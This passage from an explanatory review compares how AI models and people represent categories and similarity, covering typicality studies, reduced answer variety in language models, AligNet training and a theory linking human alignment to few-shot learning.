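Someone attending to colour would then pair the tomato with the lipstick, and the pilot and the passengers would use different weights for the same suitcases. If this is right, a designer could copy one list of numbers for each object and one list of weights for each context. The context-sensitive image model works similarly, except that it can weight any direction in the space, whereas people seem able to weight only certain dimensions.

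The reply works only if the space already contains the right dimensions. Suppose a dog scores 3 on "animal" and 0 on "paper", and a photo album scores 0 on "animal" and 3 on "paper". Their similarity is zero whatever the weights, because every product in the sum is zero. To group them as things to save from a fire, a person needs a dimension such as "impossible to replace". People who compare photographs of random objects have little reason to use that dimension, so a model of their choices may not include it, even if researchers collect more such choices.

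Weights also don't specify whether higher or lower values on a dimension make something a better example of a category. Attention to calories makes two foods with the same number of calories more alike, but the learner needs to know the goal to see that the food with the fewest calories is the best example of diet food. Weights also can't explain why people may judge a to be more like b than b is like a, because S(a, b) and S(b, a) are equal unless the weights change with the order of the comparison.

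Even a model with the right dimensions needs a rule for when to change their weights. Hong and Wang taught people two categories of semicircles that differed in size, while colour varied widely within each category, so size was the best feature for telling them apart. They then told participants about a subcategory that depended on colour. Attention weights suited to the original categories now made a prototype model worse at predicting people's answers, lowering its expected accuracy from 0.60 to 0.56. In a separate experiment, people saw one example of a new category that differed in size, and similar weights raised the model's accuracy from 0.56 to 0.64. People evidently switched between size and colour as the question required, which a model with one fixed set of weights could not reproduce.

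Human categories can use few dimensions for each task and many overall. Jha and colleagues needed only six dimensions for animals, but the models they trained on one set of pictures did poorly when tested on all six sets. The context-sensitive image model compares pictures along at most 32 directions at a time, but these directions come from a representation with 768 numbers and can change with the context.

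The total grows further when researchers ask people to describe objects instead of comparing them. Zheng and colleagues mention a study in which hundreds of people listed 2,526 different features of 541 objects. A later study collected 5,929 features for 638 objects. Many of these features are very specific or overlap, so the lists overstate the number of independent dimensions. The lists also leave features out, since few people would mention that one can throw a tomato unless the situation called for it.

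An AI system given all 66 THINGS dimensions could therefore still have much to learn, including which dimensions matter for a person's current task.

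## Whether ordinary AI models already share human categories

Developers seldom train AI models to match human categories, so comparing ordinary models with people shows how much of this structure the models learn anyway. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with people's ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories. The ratings came from three classic studies of typicality, two by Rosch and one from 1978. The models had up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

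The comparison required the lists of numbers each model uses to represent words. Companies don't release these for their leading models, so the study covers only models with public internals and leaves out GPT-5 and Claude.

### Boundaries and typical members

To see whether a model separates furniture from birds, Shani and colleagues grouped its lists of numbers with a method called k-means. The method starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each word to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers asked for as many groups as there were human categories and compared the two with

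adjusted mutual information = (I − I_chance) / (I_max − I_chance)

Here I is how much you learn about a word's human category from its group, I_chance is how much you would learn from random groups, and I_max is the most you could learn from any grouping. Groups identical to the human categories score 1, and random groups score 0 on average.

The models averaged about 0.45 when scored on their initial numbers for each word, before they take account of surrounding words, and about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Models also acquire this structure early in training. OLMo-7B, whose developers published copies saved during training, reached about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

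The exact level of agreement is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives much lower scores for the starting numbers. None exceeds 0.29, so they cannot average 0.45. But BERT-large scored higher than much larger models in both sets of scores, and the researchers report that every model did better than chance.

The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's typicality ratings. The table shows the results for the starting numbers of six models. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and the researchers used only the part that processes text.

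| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | 1978 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP (text part) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most correlations were below 0.2, and they were usually even weaker at the layer that separated the categories best. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

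Word2vec probably does better than Llama 3 on this measure because the two models' numbers serve different purposes, an explanation the researchers also favour. Word2vec dates from 2013 and is unlikely to have learned more about birds than Llama 3. It produces a list of numbers meant to represent the word itself. Llama, Gemma and Qwen process text from left to right and predict what comes next, and after "This is a robin" the next word hardly depends on how typical a bird a robin is. These models also split words into fragments, with an average of 2.2 per item for Llama. The researchers averaged the fragments' numbers, but they found no link between the number of fragments and the results. The low correlations therefore show that this measure cannot recover typicality from the models' numbers, but the models may still have learned it.

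### Do models compress better than people?

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people do, at the expense of meaning. They score a set of categories by

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits an item's category gives about which item it is. If the categories are equal in size, complexity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of categories. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. The researchers set β to 1. A lower L is better, and the models' groups had a lower L than the human categories for every number of groups the researchers tried.

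This trade-off resembles the one that explains colour names. However, research on colour names measures accuracy against how people see colours, whereas Shani and colleagues measure distortion in the model's own similarity space, even when they score the human categories. They also form the models' groups with k-means, which is designed to minimise distortion in that space.

Suppose a model arranges four animals along a line by how much time they spend in water, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 5 and the seal at 6. With two groups, k-means puts the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, whereas people group the two birds together and the two mammals together. Suppose also that people's own similarity space has the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 5 and the seal at 6. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, and their scores are as follows.

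| Grouping | L in the model's space | L in people's space |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and bat, penguin and seal | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1 + 6.25 = 7.25 |
| Robin and penguin, bat and seal | 1 + 6.25 = 7.25 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

Human categories and k-means clusters each score better in the space they came from. For a given number of groups, human categories can't have lower distortion in a model's space than the best grouping k-means could find there. The result isn't mathematically guaranteed, because k-means sometimes misses the best grouping and ignores complexity, but it mostly repeats the earlier finding that the two groupings differ. To show that people compress less efficiently, researchers would also have to score both groupings in a space built from human similarity judgments.

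Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept inefficient categories because these support flexible reasoning. They point out that L did not predict 13 models' scores on a test of general knowledge (r = −0.20). This result shows that compact categories don't make a model more capable, but it provides no evidence about people.

*Evolution and Compression in LLMs* gives better evidence that some models oversimplify. Imel and Zaslavsky had language models repeatedly relearn invented systems of colour names. The systems became more efficient, as they do when people relearn them. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of simple and complex systems found in human languages, and the other models settled on simple ones.

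### Words on their own and words in context

The word "bat" alone could mean the animal or the sports equipment. To avoid this ambiguity, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models descriptions. Each prompt contained several descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to supply the word. The researchers used the numbers the model computed from the new description as its representation of the concept. After 24 examples, Llama 3 70B produced the exact word 89% of the time.

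These representations matched human judgments much better than those of FastText, a program similar to word2vec. Their similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText. On the odd-one-out task from THINGS, Llama's choices matched people's 52.4% of the time and FastText's 43.5%. The best possible score, or noise ceiling, was about 67%, so Llama came a little over halfway from guessing to that ceiling.

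In Shani and colleagues' test of typicality, the same Llama model had done far worse than word2vec. The two studies used different human data, so context may not explain the whole reversal. Still, how researchers extract a representation can evidently matter as much as which model they test. Llama's similarity table also changed with the amount of context. The table it produced after one example correlated at 0.80 with its table after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 when it had seen 24.

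### Asking models for their judgments

Researchers can also treat a model like a participant and ask it questions. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, chose this approach because nobody knows which of a model's internal numbers correspond to human knowledge, and the right ones may differ between models. They asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about 128 THINGS objects, in the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" From the answers they built a 30-dimensional similarity space for each model. They rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human one as closely as possible, then calculated

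R² = 1 − (remaining squared error / total variation in the human space)

The strongest predictor of a good fit was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Across four models with public copies from different stages of training, the average R² was 0.27 before this training, 0.33 after the models had learned from example answers, and 0.37 after they had also learned which of two answers people preferred. Individual models varied, and Llama 3.1 8B's fit worsened before it improved.

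Some of this gain may come from models getting better at taking the test. A model that has not learned to follow instructions may continue the text without answering the question, and its erratic answers would produce a distorted similarity space even if its concepts were human-like. Models that scored higher on a separate test of following instructions had similarity spaces closer to the human one (r = 0.68). The correlation with general knowledge was about as strong (r = 0.71), so following instructions is probably not the whole explanation.

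More capable models did not always match people more closely. Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, and it fitted the human space less well than some open models with much lower scores on other tests. FastText did notably well despite being far smaller than any of the language models. Training on images as well as text did not improve the fit. Larger models fitted better on average, but size made no difference once the researchers controlled for the models' other features. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models with 20 people on ratings of 766 words. Larger models also came closer to people in that study, but not on every dimension, and size accounted for only 16% of the variation in how well the models matched.

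Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several models that accept pictures rate how similar the rocks looked in all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space and compared it with one built from human ratings. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 on lightness, 0.91 on shininess and 0.86 on grain size, but only 0.32 on whether a rock was reddish or greenish. The last correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used ten dimensions for GPT-4o. Its ratings did reflect the difference in colour, but that difference was not among the eight dimensions that best summarized them.

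The researchers then tested whether these spaces could predict how people classify rocks. In an earlier experiment, participants had learned to classify 120 of the rocks into ten geological types. The researchers used the generalized context model, which compares each item with stored examples, to predict the participants' answers from each space.

| Source of the similarity space | Variation in people's answers explained |
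|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout's ratings | 86.0% |
| People's ratings | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B's ratings | 75.7% |
| CLIP's internal numbers | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50's internal numbers | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's ratings predicted people's behaviour better than people's own ratings did. Sanders and colleagues think this is because the human ratings are noisy. Only one or two people rated most pairs, so one careless answer could misplace a rock, whereas the model rated every pair in the same way. Ratings from more people might predict behaviour as well as the model's, or better. When the researchers added five more dimensions that people had rated and let the attention weights vary, GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared (92.8% to 92.1%). These results cover only rocks, but they are strong evidence that some models' judgments can substitute for the average person's.

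Models do much worse when researchers ask an open question. Chlapanis and colleagues had models list properties of abstract words instead of rating them. The correlation with people's lists was 0.30 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against a ceiling of 0.97. In a second experiment with 235 abstract words, the best score was 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92.

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two Gemma 3 models and found features that tracked dimensions such as sensation and social life. When they strengthened one of these features, the model listed more properties of that kind. So a study of ratings and a study of free lists can both be right even if they reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

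### Learning a word from examples

Even a model that judges similarity much as people do may not apply a new category to the same things. Suppose someone shows you three pictures of Dalmatians and calls each dog by the same unfamiliar word. You would probably not use the word for a cow. If it meant any animal, and one animal picture in 100 showed a Dalmatian, the chance that three pictures chosen at random would all show Dalmatians would be one in a million. If the pictures showed a Dalmatian, a pig and a parrot, you would apply the word much more widely.

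Vera's *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) tested whether visual similarity could explain this behaviour, using data from 520 adults and eight image networks that had not been trained on human similarity judgments. The networks' similarities correlated with human ones in every case, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.70 for seven of the eight on two datasets. The correlation for a network with random connections was only 0.11. Within the category people were learning about, pictures further from the examples were also less likely to receive the new word.

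Similarity did not account for the effect of variety, though. After three narrow examples, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to only 1.1% of the pictures that matched it most broadly, such as other kinds of animal. After three varied examples, they extended it to 77.5%. Yet the pictures' distances from the average example differed only modestly between the two conditions. Vera tried a rule that accepts every picture within a fixed distance of that average. With the best network and cut-off, acceptance under this rule rose by 67 percentage points, compared with 76 for people.

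That shortfall is small, equivalent to about one picture in 12, and the comparison was exploratory. The comparison also tests only similarity, whereas a language model might be able to reason about why somebody chose three Dalmatians. But it shows why a high score on similarity judgments doesn't establish that a model would learn new categories as people do.

### The average person and the spread of people

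Suppose three people rate how good an example of furniture a rug is, and give it 2, 5 and 8. Their ratings differ by an average of 4 points. A model that always answers 5 differs from them by an average of only 2. Its answer is closer to their ratings, on average, than those ratings are to one another, but it doesn't show that the people disagree.

*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) compared a language model's word associations with people's for 25 concepts that involve social norms and values. For 22 of them, the model was on average closer to any given person than people were to one another. But the differences between people varied about 3.4 times as much as the differences between the model's repeated answers. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* points out that large collections of similarity judgments, including THINGS, often record only one person's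 answer to each question. Comparisons with such data can show that a model matches the general pattern of human judgments, but not whether it reproduces the range of human opinion.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured this loss of variety in current models. The October 2026 version covers 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," up to eight times. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with people's first responses in an earlier study, which had asked them to list as many members of each category as they could.

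| Category and answer | Models' answers | People's first responses |
|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit: orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable: tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Country: United States | 0.2% | 66% |

Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of models' responses and 36% of people's. Countries were the main exception, because most participants named their own country.

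The comparison is inexact because the people were American students in about 2004 who were starting a list, whereas the models had to give a single word. Counting every answer also mixes the variety within each model with the variety between models. Parikh therefore gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The models' variety was then equivalent to 2.2 equally popular answers per category, compared with 8.9 for people. Even so, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given.

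Judging by these answers, models seem to distinguish typical members of a category, even though Shani and colleagues' measure barely detects this in the models' internal numbers. Models overwhelmingly choose a hammer as a tool, a rose as a flower and a carrot as a vegetable. Word frequency alone doesn't explain these choices. In 82 of the 96 categories, the models' favourite answer was a less common word than another answer they gave. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. However, when models have to choose one member, they favour a single answer far more strongly than people do.

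Much of this concentration appears when developers train a model on example answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% at that stage, and later training changed it little. Some of the rise comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. But when Parikh had the model rank the most popular answers, it put the most common one first in 68% of categories both before and after this stage. The training therefore seems to increase how often the model gives an answer it already ranked first. This may help explain why the same kind of training brings models closer to average human similarity judgments while making their answers less varied.

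Raising a setting called temperature makes a model's answers more random. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) tested this with three models and 490 words, asking each model 100 times per word for the first word that came to mind. At every temperature tested, the answers varied less than those of 100 people. Higher temperatures added variety but also made the answers less typical of people.

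## Training models towards human categories and what it gains

Ordinary models already reproduce much of how people judge similarity, so training them towards human categories is worth the effort only if it adds something. It might only improve their predictions of human judgments, or it might also help with tasks that do not involve imitating people, such as learning a new category from one example or recognizing objects in unusual pictures. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mainly with image networks.

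### Labels that record disagreement

An image classifier usually learns from one correct label per picture. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) replaced that label with the distribution of people's answers. They had 2,571 people sort 10,000 tiny photographs into ten categories, which gave 511,400 answers, about 51 per photograph.

The network gives each category c a probability, and training reduces

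loss = −Σ (share of people who chose c) × log(network's probability for c)

Suppose 70% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 30% call it a dog. One network gives "cat" a probability of 0.70, "dog" 0.25 and "truck" 0.05. Another also gives "cat" 0.70, but gives "dog" 0.05 and "truck" 0.25. If the training label is simply "cat", both networks have a loss of 0.36. If the label is the 70/30 split of human answers, the first has a loss of 0.67 and the second 1.15, so training discourages the second network from favoring "truck", which no one chose, over "dog".

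Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network both ways. Training on the human answers raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on new photographs from the same collection, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar photographs, where a zebra counted as a horse. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right. These gains are small, and each network had only 9,000 training pictures. The best classifiers of the time had nearly perfect accuracy on this collection.

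The method is also expensive. ImageNet, a standard training collection, has about 1.28 million photographs, so 51 answers for each would total about 65 million.

### A teacher that imitates people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) later avoided this cost with AligNet, a method that trains one network to imitate people and then uses that network to produce the judgments. Their paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

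The imitator, or teacher, was a large version of SigLIP, a network that had learned to match pictures with captions. The researchers left its connections alone and changed only the list of 1,152 numbers, x, that it computes for each picture:

x′ = Wx + b

They chose the weights W and the constants b to predict people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. Most triplets had only one recorded answer, so they used a statistical model to estimate how divided people would be over each one, then fitted the teacher to those estimates. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling so that the teacher would keep the fine distinctions it already made. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, and the noise ceiling was about 67%.

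The researchers then sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's new numbers. They made ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher estimate how likely each picture was to be the odd one out. Other networks, the students, learned to reproduce these estimates by reducing

loss = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k) + λ × (total squared change in the student's connections)

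where p_k is the teacher's probability that picture k is the odd one out and q_k is the student's. The second term discourages the student from forgetting what it already knows.

One of the students originally placed lizards near plants and fruits that had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Suppose it is given a lizard, a bird and a fern, and assigns the bird a 60% chance of being the odd one out, the fern 30% and the lizard 10%. If the teacher assigns the bird 15%, the fern 80% and the lizard 5%, the first term of the loss is 0.54. The term falls to 0.03 if the student changes its figures to 20%, 70% and 10%. Over many such triplets, the student moves lizards away from ferns and towards other animals, as this network did.

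The student models were never trained directly on human judgments. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), this extra training takes several orders of magnitude less computing than retraining them from scratch.

### Scoring above human agreement

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. Some triplets showed three different categories, such as a dog, a fish and a chair. Others showed three members of one category, or two members of one category and one of another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched the most common human answer.

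The table shows four of the seven students before and after training. ViT-L had learned from ImageNet's labels, CapPa by writing captions, SigLIP (a smaller version than the teacher) by matching pictures with captions, and DINOv2 from pictures alone.

| Model | Three categories | One category | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
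| SigLIP | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| Human agreement | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on triplets that compared three broad categories. The seven student models scored between 35% and 57% on these before training and between 66% and 69% afterwards. Before training, ViT-L did little better than guessing, although it could already tell when two pictures belonged to the same category. Learning to name objects had evidently taught it little about how the categories relate to each other.

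All seven students scored above the human figure for these triplets, but this doesn't mean they understand human similarity better than people do. The human figure is how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four. Suppose a triplet has two plausible answers, and each person independently chooses the first with 60% probability. A model that always gives the first answer will match the majority of five people 68% of the time. One person will match the majority of the other four only 53% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. The model scores higher because people sometimes give the less popular answer. The human figure is therefore not a noise ceiling for these models. On THINGS, where models must match individual answers, the best student scored 62.5%, which is below the noise ceiling.

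The students' uncertainty also became a better guide to which triplets people find hard. People took longer over triplets that divided opinion. On the broad triplets, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and these response times rose from 0.18 or less before training to roughly 0.4 to 0.5 afterwards.

Some models come close to the human figure without AligNet. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with stronger models, scored 61.3% on the broad triplets when the researchers showed it the pictures and asked. That is below the trained students but about the same as one person's score.

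### What the human judgments contribute

Muttenthaler and colleagues next tested whether the students had improved at other tasks. To test one-shot learning, they trained a simple classifier on the student's numbers for one labelled picture of each category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at telling pet breeds apart.

They also tested the models under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every student model on all four tests of this kind. It also improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that most networks misclassify but most people recognize, by an average of 5.6 percentage points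 and at most 9.5.

After this training, SigLIP was slightly worse at recognizing blurred or noisy pictures, sculptures and drawings. On similar tests, its successor, SigLIP2, either barely changed or got worse. The Max Planck Society's statement that the models "exhibit no loss in performance" is therefore too strong.

A student could also improve just because it copied a stronger network. To check this, the researchers repeated the process with a version of the same teacher that had not been fitted to human choices. The next table compares the results on the broad triplets from Levels. It also includes the results of skipping the teacher and applying the linear adjustment to the student's own numbers.

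| Model | Original | Linear adjustment only | Copying the ordinary teacher | Copying the fitted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

Fitting the teacher to people clearly matters for agreement with people. But for CapPa and SigLIP, the linear adjustment alone did as well as the whole process. Those networks must already have contained the distinctions people use, but given them too little weight or mixed them with others. This supports the view that much human structure arises in capable models anyway, even if their raw similarity scores don't show it. ViT-L gained far less from the adjustment and seems to have required new information from the teacher.

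The human judgments contributed much less to one-shot learning. Students that copied the ordinary teacher got most of the improvement over the original models, and students that copied the fitted teacher did slightly better in 80 of 110 comparisons. The choice of triplets mattered more. Students trained on random triplets did substantially worse than those trained on triplets of two related pictures and an unrelated one. Grouping the pictures by their ImageNet labels worked as well as grouping them by the teacher's clusters.

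Some evidence suggests that human judgments matter more for distribution shift. Even the teacher improved on those tests when the researchers trained it on its own adjusted judgments, and some of the smaller students overtook it on one test. Since the teacher was not copying a stronger network, the researchers suggest that the human part of the data was responsible for its improvement. This evidence is only indirect, because training on well-chosen triplets could have helped the teacher regardless of who judged them.

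In a further experiment, the researchers looked for pairs of pictures whose similarity differed most between the two versions of one student. Each pair came from a single ImageNet category, such as golf carts. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures were in content, ignoring superficial features such as colour. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the student that had copied the fitted teacher, and at −0.12 with those from the other student. Every person's ratings matched the first student's similarities more closely. The instructions favoured a model that groups things by meaning, so the result shows what kind of similarity the students learned, but not that people always judge similarity this way.

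Google DeepMind (2025) called AligNet a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". The experiments support a narrower claim because they measured accuracy and agreement with human judgments, not whether people could predict or rely on the models.

AligNet also gives each pair of pictures one fixed similarity, whatever the context. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, AligNet students gained about nine percentage points from context. The original networks gained from context too, so training towards average human judgments and adjusting to context seem to solve different problems. Muttenthaler and colleagues list context, individual differences and cultural differences as limitations. They add that human judgment has flaws a technical system should perhaps not copy.

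### Eight broad classes

A network may develop human-like similarities without training on human similarity judgments. Mehta and Bonner's eight-class networks, which beat networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, also matched people better than every ready-made model in the comparison. Those models included CLIP and DINOv3, which were trained on far more pictures. The comparison did not include AligNet's students.

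Mehta and Bonner defined the classes using the numbers that an existing network computes for each ImageNet photograph. They found the direction in which these numbers vary most and split the photographs at the median along it. When the existing network was CLIP, this first split roughly separated natural things from manufactured ones. Splitting the photographs again along the next two directions gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. They then trained a new network from scratch to predict each photograph's class. A class label carries at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for a label that picks out one of 1,000 categories.

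Mehta and Bonner used several controls to find out what produced the effect:

| Change to the experiment | Match to human similarity judgments |
|---|---|
| Classes from three other networks | Better than 1,000 categories with eight or more classes |
| Classes from higher levels of WordNet, a database of word meanings | Better than 1,000 categories with ten or more classes |
| Eight classes chosen by hand | Better than 1,000 categories, slightly worse than CLIP's eight |
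| Only 10,000 training pictures, about 1% of the total | Better than 1,000 categories with all the pictures |

The result also held for three more modern network designs, but it depended on the type of class. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs by their raw pixels, which reflect things like brightness, networks trained on those classes matched brain recordings worse than an untrained network did.

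These controls show that a network can come close to human similarity judgments without learning from any, but not that it can do so without human categories. AlexNet and one of the other source networks had learned ImageNet's categories, which people had defined, and CLIP had learned from captions. People had also compiled WordNet. For the handmade classes, the researchers combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, because earlier research had found these distinctions important in the human visual system. The labels also added information beyond the 10,000 pictures, since they came from a network that had been trained on vastly more. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that a label's small size does not limit how much the source network had to learn to produce it.

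DINOv3 is the most informative source, because it learned from pictures without labels or captions. Networks that learned its eight classes beat the 1,000-category network, but those that learned only two or four of its classes did not reliably beat it. This suggests that the useful broad classes are partly present in photographs themselves. But people chose what to photograph, and all the new networks trained on ImageNet pictures, which people had collected to illustrate particular categories.

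The test also favours broad distinctions, because random THINGS objects seldom belong to the same narrow category. Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network matched people better for 82% of the objects and, on average, in all ten of the larger groups they examined, such as living things. But they compared each object's similarities to all the others, so a gorilla's score depended mostly on how the network related gorillas to unrelated objects such as hammers and cakes. The score is therefore little evidence of whether the network could relate gorillas to chimpanzees as people do. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognizing particular objects requires finer learning, and suggest teaching broad classes first and details later.

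### Practice at learning new categories

People keep learning new categories, and the need to learn them quickly may shape how they represent things. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*. They used meta-learning, in which a model is trained on many learning tasks until it becomes good at learning new ones.

The training required thousands of tasks. To create them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into more interpretable features. In CLIP, it found features that responded to things like fabric items or small animals. Each of 7,251 features became a task. The model was shown up to 120 pictures in a row and had to predict whether each one had the feature and how strongly. It received the right answer after each picture, but no description of the feature.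 To do well, it had to work out the category from a few examples, much like the participants in the 1961 experiment.

One of four existing networks, with its connections fixed, converted each picture into numbers for the model. The researchers tested only a linear transformation of these numbers, which the model learned. AligNet's designers made the same kind of change to their teacher, but here no human choices guided it.

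For all four networks, the transformed numbers predicted people's choices in THINGS better than the originals did. On Levels, they did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the other was unclear. The researchers then gave a simple learning model the same examples and feedback as 91 people who had learned a hidden rule, such as whether an object belonged in a kitchen. The model's choices were closer to people's when it used the transformed numbers. In a similar experiment with 82 people learning which objects earned rewards, the transformation helped for only two of the four networks.

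To test whether these gains came from practice at learning or just from exposure to useful concepts, the researchers trained a control model on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each, so it never had to work out which task it was doing. The meta-learned model predicted people's behaviour better than the control in most comparisons, though the control was competitive in four. It also better predicted activity in the brain areas that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes, although the recordings came from only three people.

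Demircan and colleagues also conclude that the tasks must involve clear, high-level concepts. Two other kinds of task worked less well: 499 tasks from an earlier stage of CLIP, which involved textures and parts of objects, and 768 from CLIP's raw numbers, which mix several concepts together. Both sets were small, so the number of tasks may account for part of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks inherit CLIP's concepts. The model was therefore trained on categories that were already fairly human, as Mehta and Bonner's networks were.

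### Disagreement as noise

Sucholutsky and Griffiths offer a theory of why agreement with people should help a model learn from few examples. Suppose a person wants to teach a model about a new object and can only answer questions like "is it closer to b than to c?" If the person and the model arrange the familiar objects the same way, each answer rules out part of the space where the new object could be. With n familiar objects in d dimensions, the minimum number of answers needed to locate the new object grows in proportion to d × log n. Low-dimensional representations therefore have another advantage, since halving the number of dimensions roughly halves the number of answers needed.

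Now suppose that the person and the model disagree on a share ε of such comparisons. Each answer then has a probability ε of misleading the model, as if it had come over a noisy telephone line. Information theory gives the number of useful bits in each answer:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The model needs 1/C times as many answers as it would with perfect agreement.

| Comparisons on which they disagree | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
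|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

In the butterfly example, the invented person and model disagreed on 4 of 12 comparisons, so this model would need about 12 times as many answers. In the theory, labelled examples work like sets of comparisons, so a model that disagrees more with its teacher also needs more examples.

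The last row of the table shows why very low agreement can also help. If a model disagrees with a person 90% of the time, reversing every answer makes it agree 90% of the time. The theory predicts a U-shaped relationship between agreement and learning, in which models with high or very low agreement learn better from few examples than models in between.

The formula treats disagreements as random, but real ones often cluster around particular things. A model that misjudges only butterflies would learn about beetles as quickly as one that agrees with people about everything, but it might never learn about moths. The figures in the table are better read as an illustration of how sharply learning can slow as disagreements increase than as predictions for a particular model.

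Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned 100 categories from 1 to 80 examples of each, and did find a U-shaped relationship between alignment and accuracy. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in one-shot learning. A similar pattern appeared when they tested the models on unusual pictures. The table shows the average accuracy of the five most aligned models, the five closest to average alignment and the five least aligned, with alignment measured by Pearson's correlation.

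| Test pictures | Highest alignment | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and statues | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

On this evidence, Sucholutsky and Griffiths say that alignment with people is often "a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data and coping with unfamiliar pictures. The most aligned models did best, but some of the least aligned also did well. They suggest that if high alignment is impractical, it may be better to avoid alignment altogether, since a partial increase could move a model from the low-alignment end of the U into the middle, where models do worse.

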